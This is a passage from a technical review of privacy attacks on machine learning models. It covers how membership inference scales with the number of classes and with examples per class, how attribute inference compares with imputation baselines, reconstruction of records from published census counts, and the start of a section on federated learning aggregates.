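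Training a model to act as an assistant does not remove the trace of documents it saw earlier. Banaei and colleagues put their model through the Allen Institute's full procedure for turning OLMo 2 1B into a chatbot. Afterwards, 89% of the average effect of having seen a document remained, as did 74% of the attack's AUC advantage over guessing. Results on a base model are therefore some evidence about the assistant built from it, although a public chatbot may not provide the token probabilities that these attacks need.

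For a very large pre-trained model, a failed loss-threshold attack is thus weak evidence that no trace of the training data remains. The main obstacle to a better test is computing power, since training 128 reference models as large as the target, on as much data, would take 128 times as much as training the target. Banaei and colleagues' design needs much less because it repeats only about the last 1% of training. A developer could use the same approach to test documents added late in training, but it would not measure the risk to earlier documents.

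## Accounting for the number of classes and examples per class

A training set of 50,000 records might contain 25,000 in each of two classes or 50 in each of a thousand. Attacks usually succeed more often against a classifier trained on the second set. This could be because the set has more classes (C) or fewer examples per class (S), and splitting a fixed number of records into more classes changes both. An experiment can keep S fixed while adding classes, but this also increases the training set size n.

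### Early experiments

Shokri and colleagues grouped customers' shopping histories into 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 purchasing styles. For each grouping, they used Google's prediction service to train a model on 10,000 records. Half of the tested records were members of the training set, so guessing would give a precision of 50%.

| Classes | Average examples per class | Model's accuracy on new records | Attack precision |
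|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| 20 | 500 | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 200 | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| 100 | 100 | 65.9% | 93.5% |

All five models classified at least 99.9% of their training records correctly, so the generalisation gap grew as C rose and S fell. The experiment can't separate the effects of these three changes. *Use the Spear as a Shield* (2020) repeated the experiment with less overfitted models and found the same pattern, with attack accuracy rising from 49.5% for two classes to 76.0% for 100.

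Shokri and colleagues also varied the training set size on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Training images | Average images per class | Median attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 250 | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 500 | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | 1,500 | 71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,600 | 46 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,520 | 105 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19,920 | 199 | 98% |
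| CIFAR-100 | 29,540 | 295 | 97% |

With about 10,000 training images each, attack precision was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CIFAR-100. With similar numbers of images per class, it was 78% on CIFAR-10 (250 per class) and 97% on CIFAR-100 (295 per class). Having fewer images per class therefore does not explain the whole difference.

However, these models were heavily overfitted. Even with the largest training sets, they classified only 60% of new CIFAR-10 images and 20% of new CIFAR-100 images correctly. If a model correctly classifies all its training images but only 20% of new ones, an attacker who calls every correctly classified image a member already has 83% precision.

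*Practical Blind Membership Inference Attack via Differential Comparisons* (2021) split CIFAR-100 into subsets of 2, 10, 50, 70 and 100 classes. Every attack it tested improved as classes were added, most steeply when there were few classes. The paper attributes this to poorer generalisation in models with more classes. If each subset kept all the images in its classes, the number of examples per class (S) stayed the same while the training set size (n) grew fiftyfold, so the larger training sets were more exposed.

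### Why attacks on two-class models often fail

Good generalisation is the simplest explanation for the weak results on two-class models. Shokri and colleagues attacked a model that uses census data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. The model was 84.8% accurate on training records and 84.2% accurate on new ones, and the attack's precision was 50.3%.

They also suggested that a two-class model gives the attacker too little information. Its two output probabilities add up to one, so the attacker gets only one independent number, while a model with 100 classes returns a hundred probabilities. But in their own tests of defences, attack accuracy fell only from 92% to 89% when a 100-class shopping model returned just its top class and that class's probability. *ML-Leaks* (2018) likewise found that using more of the output probabilities made little difference on most datasets.

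A single probability may still be more informative when there are more classes. In the experiment with subsets of CIFAR-100, an attack that used only the highest probability was the weakest attack when there were two classes, but it improved when there were 100.

*Towards Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks* (2018) offers another explanation, in which a classifier divides the space of possible records into as many regions as there are classes. With only a few large regions, many records may lie far from any boundary, and the model can classify them confidently whether or not it trained on them.

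Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. They had each model classify a million random points to estimate how much of the space each class filled. In the two-class shopping model, one class filled almost all of it. Attacks did poorly on that class and well on the other, so the average AUC was close to 0.5.

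Zhao and colleagues made many of the non-members in this test by changing some of a real member's purchases, and most such records don't resemble real customers. The effect could therefore be larger or smaller in practice. But the result shows that a near-random average on a two-class model can hide an exposed class. A hospital whose model detects one disease should test the attack separately on patients with and without the disease.

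Attack precision also depends on the difficulty of the task. Shokri and colleagues' attack on a model trained on 10,000 handwritten digits in ten classes had a precision of only 51.7%. Their attack on a CIFAR-10 model with the same n, C and S had a median precision of 72%. They attributed the weak result on digits partly to the small variation within each class.

### A classifier that stores one average per class

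Tobaben and colleagues worked out how attack success should depend on S in a simplified version of fine-tuning. Developers often keep a pre-trained image model fixed and train only a new final layer, which has one list of weights per class. The simplified version replaces each list with the average of that class's training records.

The records in each class are normally distributed around a true centre m with covariance Σ. The classifier averages S training records from each class. To classify a record x, it measures x's similarity to each class by taking the inner product of x with that class's average. The attacker sees the inner product for x's own class.

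If x is a member, it makes up 1/S of that average. This shifts the inner product by x · (x − m) / S compared with an average over other records. The random choice of the other records moves it by about √(xᵀΣx) / √S. Dividing the shift by the noise gives a signal-to-noise ratio of

r = k / √S, where k = x · (x − m) / √(xᵀΣx)

k depends on the record but not on the amount of data. The square-root decline is the same as for the hospital's published averages, except that S replaces n because each class has its own average.

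LiRA is the best possible attack on this classifier because the scores follow a bell curve exactly. If k is positive, its success on the record is

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + r)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. When r is small, the increase from FPR to TPR is roughly r times the height of the bell curve at the cutoff. Membership advantage at a fixed FPR is therefore proportional to 1/√S, and a graph of its logarithm against log S is a straight line with a slope of −0.5.

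The approximation is poor when r is not small, especially at a low FPR. Suppose k is 10 and S rises from 100 to 10,000, so that r falls from 1 to 0.1. The advantage falls by a factor of about 15 at an FPR of 10%, and by a factor of about 44, from 1.7% to 0.04%, at an FPR of 0.1%. The decline slows to roughly a factor of ten for every hundredfold increase in S only after S passes 10,000.

The number of classes does not appear in the formula, because each average depends only on records from its own class. In this simplified classifier, splitting a fixed training set into more classes increases leakage only by reducing S.

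### Tests on fine-tuned image models

Tobaben and colleagues tested the prediction on six image datasets with 2 to 100 classes. They trained a new final layer on top of a pre-trained vision transformer with about 86 million parameters, then attacked the fine-tuned models using LiRA with 256 reference models. They included only tasks on which the fine-tuned model was more than 80% accurate, since a developer would be unlikely to use a worse one. These are some of the results at an FPR of 0.1%, each the median of six runs.

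| Dataset | Classes | Examples per class | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Camelyon (pathology images) | 2 | 256 | 3.2% |
| Patch Camelyon | 2 | 4,096 | 0.7% |
| Patch Camelyon | 2 | 65,536 | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8 | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 128 | 8.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2,048 | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 16 | 32.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 128 | 11.4% |

They then fitted one equation to the results on all six datasets:

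log₁₀(TPR − FPR) = β_S · log₁₀ S + β_C · log₁₀ C + β₀

| FPR | β_S | β_C | β₀ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.506 | 0.090 | 0.314 | 0.952 |
| 1% | −0.555 | 0.182 | 0.083 | 0.946 |
| 0.1% | −0.627 | 0.300 | −0.173 | 0.930 |

R² is the share of the variation that the equation explains, so the fit is very good. The equation also predicted results for a different pre-trained model, ResNet-50, reasonably well, with an R² of 0.907 at an FPR of 10% and 0.790 at 0.1%. The slope for S is close to the theoretical −0.5 at an FPR of 10% and steeper at lower FPRs. The steeper slope may be due to a strong signal, which also makes the decline steeper at lower FPRs in the formula for the simplified classifier.

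The slope for C is less reliable. Each dataset in the fit had a fixed number of classes, so the equation can't fully separate the effect of C from other differences between the datasets. In another experiment, Tobaben and colleagues kept S at 32 and trained on random selections of classes from the same dataset. The table gives the median TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Dataset | 2 classes | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
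|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.1% | 11.5% | 12.3% | | | |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 3.9% | 4.7% | 10.3% | | | |
| Pets | 0.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 6.9% | 13.6% | |
| Resisc45 (aerial images) | 4.3% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 10.8% | 19.5% | |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.5% | 6.1% | 12.1% | 11.8% | 15.3% | 21.1% |

With S fixed, more classes generally made the attack stronger. On CIFAR-100, the advantage rose about sixfold between 2 and 64 classes, whereas the fitted equation predicts slightly less than threefold. The training set size n grew from 64 to 2,048 images over the same range, which on its own would suggest a weaker attack.

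The rise was irregular, though, and TPR also depended heavily on the dataset. With two classes and 32 images per class, TPR ranged from 0.7% on Pets to 8.0% on Patch Camelyon, which is not in the table because it has only two classes. The simplified classifier does not explain why C would matter. One possible reason is that training a real final layer adjusts the weights for all classes together, so each record also affects the weights of classes it does not belong to.

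### The same records in 10 or 100 classes

Suppose a company has 50,000 records and can sort them into either 10 or 100 equal classes. S is 5,000 with 10 classes and 500 with 100. The square-root law predicts that this tenfold fall in S alone will multiply the membership advantage by √10, or about 3.2.

The fitted equation also includes the direct effect of C and gives a larger increase.

| FPR | Predicted TPR, 10 classes | Predicted TPR, 100 classes | Increase in advantage |
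|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.4% | 23.4% | 3.9 times |
| 1% | 2.6% | 9.9% | 5.5 times |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5.5% | 8.5 times |

Both cases lie outside the range of the experiments, which went up to 2,048 examples per class for 10 classes and 128 for 100 classes. The factor of 3.2 has better support than the larger figures, because it comes from both the theory and the slopes for S within each dataset.

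The company could offset the extra classes by collecting more data. Under the square-root law, it would need ten times as many records to bring S back to 5,000. If the fitted slope for C at an FPR of 0.1% is right, it would need about 30 times as many, or 1.5 million.

### Comparing the measured risk with differential privacy

Tobaben and colleagues also asked how large S must be before the average measured risk is as low as a differential privacy guarantee would require. Such a guarantee usually has a second parameter, δ, which is a small allowance for exceptions to the e^ε limit. At a low FPR, it restricts any attack to

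TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and an FPR of 0.1%, TPR can be at most 0.27%. For a model with two classes, the fitted equation gives that TPR at about 19,000 examples per class.

| ε | S needed at FPR 10% | S needed at FPR 1% | S needed at FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5,400 | 69,000 | 320,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,100 | 16,000 | 88,000 |
| 1 | 160 | 2,700 | 19,000 |

The figure of 19,000 is consistent with the measurements on Patch Camelyon, where TPR was 0.3% with 16,384 examples per class and 0.2% with 32,768. For 100 classes, the same equation gives about 120,000 examples per class, or 12 million images in total. This estimate is rough because the largest 100-class experiment had almost a thousand times fewer examples per class.

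Having 19,000 examples per class does not give a model a privacy guarantee of ε = 1, and it is not a substitute for training with differential privacy. Differential privacy limits the risk to every record from any attack, even if the attacker knows all the other training records. The figure of 19,000 describes an average record under one attack, and the risk to the most exposed records falls more slowly as S grows. Tobaben and colleagues also warn that a model trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 would be far less vulnerable than the formal limit allows.

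A better-informed attacker can also avoid the decline. Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) tested eight attacks on fine-tuned image models in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*. Most weakened as S grew, and LiRA was the strongest in most settings. The exception was an attack that uses the model's parameters and every training record except the one being tested. It clearly beat the others on Patch Camelyon when S was large.

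The simplified classifier shows why this extra knowledge matters. An attacker who knew the exact class average and every other record in the class could subtract the other records' contribution and check whether the remainder was x. This would work for any S because the other records would no longer add noise. Few outsiders know all of this, though an insider might.

### Models trained from scratch

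The fitted equation underestimates the risk for models trained from scratch. Tobaben and colleagues compared its predictions at a false positive rate of 0.1% with the results that Carlini and colleagues obtained by training image models on 25,000 images.

| Dataset | Examples per class | Predicted TPR | Observed TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 250 | 8.5% | 27.6% |

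Tobaben and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training from scratch uses the sensitive data to set all of a model's weights, so the model may retain more information about each record. Carlini and colleagues also used a stronger version of LiRA that queries the model with several altered copies of each image.

The difference between the two datasets came closer to the theory. The advantage on CIFAR-100 was 3.3 times that on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%, and 3.0 times at an FPR of 10%. The square-root law predicts a ratio of √10, or about 3.2, from S alone. With only one pair of datasets and some figures estimated from graphs, the agreement may be a coincidence. Tobaben and colleagues caution that large networks trained from scratch may not follow a power law at all. In their derivation, the advantage shrinks only if the shift that a record causes becomes small compared with the noise, and a network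 that memorises individual records may not meet that condition.

### Classes of unequal size

In most real datasets, some classes are much smaller than others, so dividing n by C can be misleading. In the simplified classifier, a record's exposure depends on the size of its own class. Suppose nine classes have 5,500 records each and a tenth has 500. The average S is 5,000, but under the square-root law the attacker's advantage is about 3.3 times as large for members of the small class as for the others. Because these members make up only 1% of the training set, they raise the overall advantage by 2%, and an audit that reported only the average would almost certainly miss their higher exposure.

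Experiments support the general direction. *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) attacked decision trees trained on the same kind of census data that Shokri and colleagues used for their income model. People earning over $50,000 were the minority class, and the risk to them grew as the trees became more overfitted. According to the paper, their records were easier to single out because fewer others resembled them.

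Shokri and colleagues also found that attack precision was generally lower for classes with more training data, but the relationship was not simple. Classes also differ in how varied their records are and how much of the input space they fill. Class size can therefore help testers choose which groups to test first, but it does not replace testing them.

### Systems with thousands of classes

There is little evidence on how membership inference changes when a model has thousands of classes. Tobaben and colleagues tested no more than 100 classes. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* attacked a model with 1,000 classes but did not vary that number, so its results can't show a trend.

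Face recognition systems can have many more classes, because each person in the training set is a class. After training, developers usually discard the final layer and keep the part that turns a photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. The attacker then has no class probabilities to use. *FaceMAE* (2022) notes that the standard membership test was designed for small classification datasets and doesn't work for face datasets with millions of identities.

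Öztürk and Marcel (2026) ran the largest relevant experiment in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition Models*. They trained 180 face recognition models on between 1,000 and about 206,000 people. They tested whether embeddings of a person's photographs were closer together when that person was in the training set. The number of people affected the result much more than the model's size or the loss function did.

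When members and non-members came from the same collection, the membership signal weakened steadily as the number of people in the training set rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The largest models used everyone in the collection, which left no matching non-members to test. Comparisons with people from other collections made the signal look stronger than it was, because their photographs also differed in features such as pose and age.

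This is the opposite of what Tobaben and colleagues found when they added classes at a fixed S. A difference in S is unlikely to explain it, because the number of photographs per person probably changed little as Öztürk and Marcel added people. A more likely reason is that the two studies test for different kinds of membership. Tobaben and colleagues' attacker tries to find out whether a particular image was in a class that the model knows, while Öztürk and Marcel's tries to find out whether the model trained on a person at all. A model that has trained on more faces may become better at grouping photographs of people it has never seen, which would make non-members look more like members.

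The face results are therefore weak evidence about a classifier that sorts products or diagnoses into 10,000 categories and returns probabilities. Extended from 100 classes to 10,000 at the same S, the fitted equation predicts an advantage about four times as large at an FPR of 0.1%, but no experiment has tested this.

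## Testing whether attribute inference beats guessing from population data

Membership attacks usually weaken as a training set gains examples per class. The effect on attribute inference is harder to predict, because an attacker can guess a hidden value without exploiting anything about the person's own record. Record-specific inference uses a trace that the record left in the model. Population inference uses patterns that the model learned from everybody, so it would work equally well on someone who was never in the training set. Anyone judging an attribute attack on a large system has to separate the two and check whether the attacker needed the model at all.

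### Trying every possible value

The standard attack works in much the same way on a classifier as on a model that predicts a dose. The attacker fills in the missing attribute with each possible value, queries the target model on each completed record, and picks the value whose output looks most like the output for a training record, for instance the one that gives the correct class the highest probability. In many versions, the attacker multiplies each score by how common the value is in the population before choosing.

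Multiplying the model's output by the population rate can reverse the attacker's guess. Suppose a hospital's model predicts which operation a patient had, and the attacker knows everything in Anna's file except whether she smokes. The model gives her actual operation a probability of 0.70 if she is entered as a smoker and 0.64 if she is entered as a non-smoker, so from the output alone the attacker would guess that she smokes. But if only 20% of patients smoke, the weighted scores are 0.14 for "smoker" and 0.51 for "non-smoker". The attacker then guesses that she doesn't smoke, as they would have without querying the model.

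Yeom and colleagues built an attribute inference attack that uses a membership test as a subroutine. The attacker fills in the missing attribute with each possible value, runs the test on each resulting record, and picks the value most common in the population among those that pass. The attack can use any membership test, so it should improve as those tests improve.

*Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) used the model's predictions more directly. If only one value of the sensitive attribute leads the model to predict the correct class, the attacker chooses that value. If every value does, the attacker chooses the one that gives the most confident prediction, and if none does, the one that gives the least confident prediction. A variant that used only the predicted classes did about as well.

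### Telling a member from its near-copies

Zhao and colleagues argue that these attacks require too much of a membership test. When the attacker fills in a wrong value, the result is a non-member that differs from a real member in a single attribute. To find the right value, the test has to accept the real record and reject its near-copies, which Zhao and colleagues call strong membership inference. Ordinary membership inference is easier because a random non-member usually differs from every training record in many attributes.

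They proved that an attacker who succeeds at the easier task may still fail at the harder one. Their counterexample is a classifier that gives the same output for a training record and everything close to it. An attacker can often recognise a distant non-member because the classifier gets it wrong, but cannot tell a member from its neighbours.

They also proved that record-specific attribute inference requires strong membership inference, which means telling members apart from their near-copies. This holds even if the attack never runs a membership test. Suppose an attribute attack worked better on members than on other people. An attacker could then take any record, hide one attribute, run the attack, and answer "member" if it restored the original value. This would separate members from their near-copies about as well as the attribute attack separates members from strangers. The proof assumes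 that near-copies are about as plausible as real records, which is reasonable for a shopping history with one purchase removed but can fail for sparse location data.

Zhao and colleagues made near-copies of training records by changing a few attributes, then ran five membership attacks on them. On records with several hundred yes-or-no attributes, the AUC stayed below 0.6 when a copy differed in fewer than five attributes. On location check-ins, the loss-threshold attack reached an AUC of 0.7 with ten attributes changed but stayed near 0.5 with one to three changed. Training an attack on near-copies did not help.

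They then tried attribute inference itself, hiding the most informative attributes. The table gives the attribute advantage (the success rate on members minus the success rate on non-members) of an attack that picks the copy with the highest confidence.

| Target model | 1 attribute hidden | 15 hidden, all correct | 15 hidden, at least 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, 30 classes | 0.070 | 0.0008 | 0.161 |
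| Shopping, 2 classes | 0.005 | 0.00001 | 0.037 |
| Shopping, 100 classes | 0.092 | 0.0017 | 0.131 |

Recovering all 15 attributes was practically impossible, even though the location model and the 100-class shopping model classified all or nearly all training records correctly and did much worse on new ones. Approximate inference succeeded more often, but the standard for success was low, since an attacker who flipped a coin for each attribute would get at least eight of 15 right half the time.

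The result for a single attribute is less reassuring than Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that correct inference is infeasible. An advantage of 0.092 means the attacker guessed correctly about nine more times per hundred on members than on non-members. Their experiments did not test LiRA, which compares each record with its own reference models and might detect smaller differences between near-copies. The theorem applies to any attack, but the evidence that strong membership inference fails comes only from the attacks they tried.

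### More values and more missing attributes

Each additional missing attribute multiplies the number of copies the attacker must consider. One yes-or-no attribute gives two copies, while 15 give 32,768. A membership test that wrongly accepted only 1% of near-copies would be far better than the tests above. It would usually leave only the right copy when there were two, but with 32,768 it would also accept about 330 wrong ones.

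An attribute with many possible values causes the same problem. If the attribute is a number, such as age, many wrong candidates are close to the true value, and a classifier will often treat patients aged 61 and 62 alike. A lucky guess becomes less likely as the number of values rises, so the largest possible advantage increases. Yeom and colleagues give this maximum as 1 − 1/m for m equally common values, which is 0.5 for two values and 0.9 for ten. An attack on an attribute with many values is therefore less likely to succeed, but a success is stronger evidence of leakage.

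Attribute inference is easier when the model predicts a number rather than a class. Yeom and colleagues found that attribute attacks on such models worked and became stronger with overfitting. Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by how much information the known answer contains, since an exact drug dose narrows down the hidden value much more than a broad class does.

### Imputation as the baseline

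An attacker can guess many people's attributes correctly even if the model leaked nothing. Mehnaz and colleagues give the example of an attribute for which 80% of people share one value. Always guessing that value is right 80% of the time but doesn't reveal who the exceptions are. They therefore compared their attacks with random guessing and with always guessing the most common value, using measures that give no credit for the latter.

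Those baselines are still too weak, because a real attacker also knows the rest of the record. Imputation uses that knowledge by choosing the value t with the highest probability given the known attributes v:

guess = the value t that maximises Pr(t | v)

An attacker can estimate these probabilities by training a separate model on complete records from the same population. The choice of baseline can change how much better than guessing an attack appears to be. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) describes a case in which an attack's precision was 22% better than a baseline that used only the overall frequency of each value. When the baseline came from people outside the training set, the improvement fell to 3%.

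Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, found the same problem in several published attacks. When they hid people's race in US census records, always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, imputation was right 82% of the time, and the best attack, which included imputation, was right 83% of the time. Two attacks that used only the model's output were right just 6% of the time. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) warns of the same error in tests of synthetic data, where an attack may only be filling in missing values from general patterns.

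A complete test needs both imputation and a group of non-members. If imputation works equally well on members and non-members, the model's total contribution splits into two parts:

success on members − imputation = (success on members − success on non-members) + (success on non-members − imputation)

The first bracket measures record-specific inference, and the second measures what the attacker gained from population patterns in the model. Suppose imputation is correct 60% of the time, and an attack is correct 75% of the time on non-members and 77% on members. For members, the model adds 17 percentage points, two of which depend on the record having been in the training set.

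### When the attacker has little data

Imputation requires data, so how well it works depends on what data the attacker has. Jayaraman and Evans tested this on 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals. They trained a neural network on 50,000 of the records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The attacker then received 10,000 training records with ethnicity removed and had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of the candidates were Hispanic, so random picks would have a precision of about 0.28.

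They compared black-box attacks, which use only the model's outputs, with a white-box attack, which uses the activity of neurons inside the network. The white-box attacker starts with some complete records and changes the ethnicity in every non-Hispanic record to "Hispanic". The attacker then runs all the records through the model and finds the ten neurons whose activity best separates the true entries from the false ones. The attacker uses those neurons to score each patient whose ethnicity is unknown.

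The table shows the precision of the top 100 picks, by the number of complete records the attacker held.

| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Black-box attack alone | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Black-box attack with imputation | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| White-box attack alone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| White-box attack with imputation | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

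With 5,000 records, the attacker gained almost nothing from the model, since the difference between 0.62 and 0.64 is well within the variation between runs. With 50 records, imputation (0.24) did slightly worse than random picks (0.28), while the white-box attack was right about half the time (0.50). The fairest measure of the model's contribution with 50 records is therefore the white-box attack's improvement over random picks.

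Imputation also depends on the attacker having data from the right population. When Jayaraman and Evans gave the attacker 5,000 records from the smallest hospitals, where fewer patients were Hispanic, imputation's precision fell to 0.44, while the white-box attack's stayed at 0.49.

Even so, half of the white-box attacker's positive predictions on the hospital data were wrong. The attack was stronger on census records, where the attacker looked for people recorded as Asian, who made up about 6% of the candidates. With 500 records, its precision was 0.82, compared with 0.25 for imputation. White-box access is more realistic for a published model or a federated one, whose participants receive its parameters, than for a commercial service that returns only predictions.

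Nearly all of this was population inference. Jayaraman and Evans found that the white-box attack flagged with high confidence an average of 39 Hispanic patients per run whom imputation missed. When they removed these patients from the training set and retrained the model, about 23 remained exposed. About 11 other patients became exposed, so some of the change was probably ordinary variation between training runs.

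Differential privacy did not help either. With ε = 1, the white-box attack's precision was 0.49 on members and 0.48 on non-members, although the model's accuracy on new patients had fallen from 46% to 30%. An attacker with 50 records still reached a precision of 0.46. The link between ethnicity and the other attributes came from thousands of patients, so limiting each patient's influence did not remove it.

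### Whether population inference is a privacy harm

Researchers disagree about whether inferring attributes from population data violates privacy. Jayaraman and Evans cite Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, for the view that learning from population statistics is simply science. Yeom and colleagues likewise compared members with non-members, since an imputation baseline could make a model appear to leak more about its training data merely because it was more accurate.

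The privacy researcher Graham Cormode, whom Jayaraman and Evans also cite, takes the opposite view. He considers a model a privacy risk if it allows more accurate inferences about a person, whether or not that person's record was in the training data. If an insurer infers that a patient has a genetic condition, the patient is just as badly off whether the inference came from a general pattern or from the patient's own record.

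Much of the disagreement disappears when the pattern is already public, because the attacker could make the same inference without the model. The disagreement matters most when one organisation holds the only large dataset that reveals the pattern. Releasing a model can then harm people who never contributed a record, so refusing to contribute does not prevent the harm. That is a reason to count the harm when deciding whether to release the model, but not to call it leakage of the training records.

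The distinction also affects which defence makes sense. Removing a record or training with differential privacy addresses record-specific inference. To reduce population inference, a developer has to restrict access to the model or make its answers less informative. *Robust Privacy* (2026) makes answers less informative by widening the range of sensitive values consistent with a given prediction.

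### Opposite effects of a larger training set

As a training set grows, each record usually has less effect on the model, which weakens record-specific inference. But the model may also learn population patterns more accurately, which strengthens population inference. Yeom and colleagues' analysis of models that predict a number allows a worked example.

Suppose a model predicts a dose 15 milligrams lower for a smoker than for an otherwise identical non-smoker, and half the patients smoke. The attacker knows the true dose and chooses the value whose prediction is closer. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the attacker is right with probability

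Φ(τ / 2σ)

where τ is the 15-milligram difference and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The errors are smaller on members, so the attack works better on them. In this hypothetical case, more data makes the model less overfitted and slightly more accurate on new patients.

| | Small training set | Large training set |
|---|---|---|
| σ on members | 5 mg | 9 mg |
| σ on non-members | 10 mg | 9.5 mg |
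| Attacker correct on members | 93.3% | 79.8% |
| Attacker correct on non-members | 77.3% | 78.5% |
| Attribute advantage | 0.160 | 0.013 |

Members are much safer with the large training set, but non-members are slightly more exposed. An audit that reported only the attribute advantage would show a twelvefold improvement, even though the attacker still guesses correctly almost four times out of five.

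The result also depends on how strongly the hidden attribute affects the prediction. With the small training set, a difference of 1 milligram would give an advantage of only 0.02, because the model's errors would hide it. A difference of 60 milligrams would give an advantage of about 0.001, because the attacker would be right about nearly everyone. A low advantage can therefore mean either that the attack fails or that it works on the whole population.

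More training records improve population inference only up to a point. Once a model has learned how smoking relates to dose, more records add little, and the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between patients that the known attributes don't explain. How much an attacker gains from the model also depends on how much data they already have. If a health service trains on five million patients and the attacker has 50 records, the model may contain many patterns that the attacker could not otherwise find. A competitor with a million records of its own would gain much less.

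There is little direct evidence on these effects. In the most relevant experiment, Zhao and colleagues measured attribute advantage on the 100-class shopping data with 15 attributes hidden.

| Records in the whole experiment | Advantage, all 15 correct | Advantage, at least 8 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.002 | 0.118 |
| 40,000 | 0.005 | 0.098 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.066 |
| 200,000 | 0.003 | 0.026 |

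Exact inference failed at every size, while approximate inference became much weaker as the generalisation gap narrowed. The study's usual split for this attack used only a quarter of the records to train the target model, so the training set probably grew from about 5,000 to 50,000 records. The attacker's reference data would have grown in proportion, and few real attackers could get that much data.

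The advantage also fell unevenly, by a factor of 1.8 over the first fivefold increase and 2.5 over the final doubling, so neither a square-root law nor a straight line would reliably predict the result for a million records. Because advantage subtracts the success rate on non-members, the experiment doesn't show whether population inference improved.

Other experiments leave that question open. Jayaraman and Evans varied the attacker's data but always trained the target on 50,000 records. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) used the same training set size in newer versions of the experiments on the same two datasets, and varied how strongly the sensitive attribute correlated with the model's output. To measure both effects, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on, say, 50,000, 500,000 and 5 million records, then compare the attack's results on members and non-members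 with imputation at each size.

### Attacks on published counts

An organisation can also expose attributes without releasing a model. Suppose Anna is the only 43-year-old woman on her city block, and the census office publishes a table of the block's Hispanic residents by age and sex. If the table includes a 43-year-old woman, she must be Anna, so Anna is Hispanic.

Claims about such attacks also need a baseline. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* describes a dispute over US census data. John Abowd, then the Census Bureau's chief scientist, said an attack could correctly reconstruct 46% of the population's records and re-identify 17% of the population. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper responded by reconstructing records at random to measure how many would match by chance.

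In *DeSIA*, Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) ruled out imputation by replacing each person's Hispanic or non-Hispanic entry with a coin flip before computing the counts, so nothing else in the person's record could help an attacker guess it. Their attack first checks whether only one value is compatible with all the published counts. If both are possible, it uses a classifier trained on counts from 20,000 simulated datasets to choose the more likely one.

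On groups of roughly 500 people, with one published count for every four people, the attack had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier method. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 14% of the people with the sensitive value. Half of the people had that value, so about 99% of the attack's positive guesses would be correct. When the researchers excluded everyone whose value the counts determined with certainty, the attack still identified 6% at the same false positive rate.

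The coin flips make this strong evidence that counts can reveal individual values. However, Mao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew all of a person's other attributes and that nobody else in the group had the same combination. People with a unique combination become rarer as a group grows, unless the attacker also knows more about each person.

Mao and colleagues varied the number of published counts per person, not the size of the group, and found that more counts made the attack stronger. A larger population therefore gives little protection if the publisher also releases more tables. For example, a census office that covers twice as many people but still publishes detailed counts for every small block may leave each resident as exposed as before.

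## Estimating the effect of the number of participants

Federated learning also publishes a kind of average, because each round's new model combines all the participants' updates. Anyone who holds two consecutive models can subtract one from the other to get the aggregate update, and a participant can then remove their own contribution. An honest-but-curious server under secure aggregation sees the same aggregate. These attackers have a harder task than a server that receives individual updates or one that departs from the protocol. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that a server that departs from the protocol can get around secure aggregation however many people take part. Against an attacker who sees only genuine aggregates, more participants usually give more protection, but how much depends on their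 data and the size of the model.

### One record's share of an update

If each of N participants uses a batch of B records, a round of FedSGD produces this average:

aggregate = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/B) Σⱼ gᵢⱼ

Here gᵢⱼ is the gradient of participant i's record j. Each record's gradient has a weight of 1/(NB) in the aggregate, which is 1/3,200 for N = 100 participants and batches of B = 32 records.

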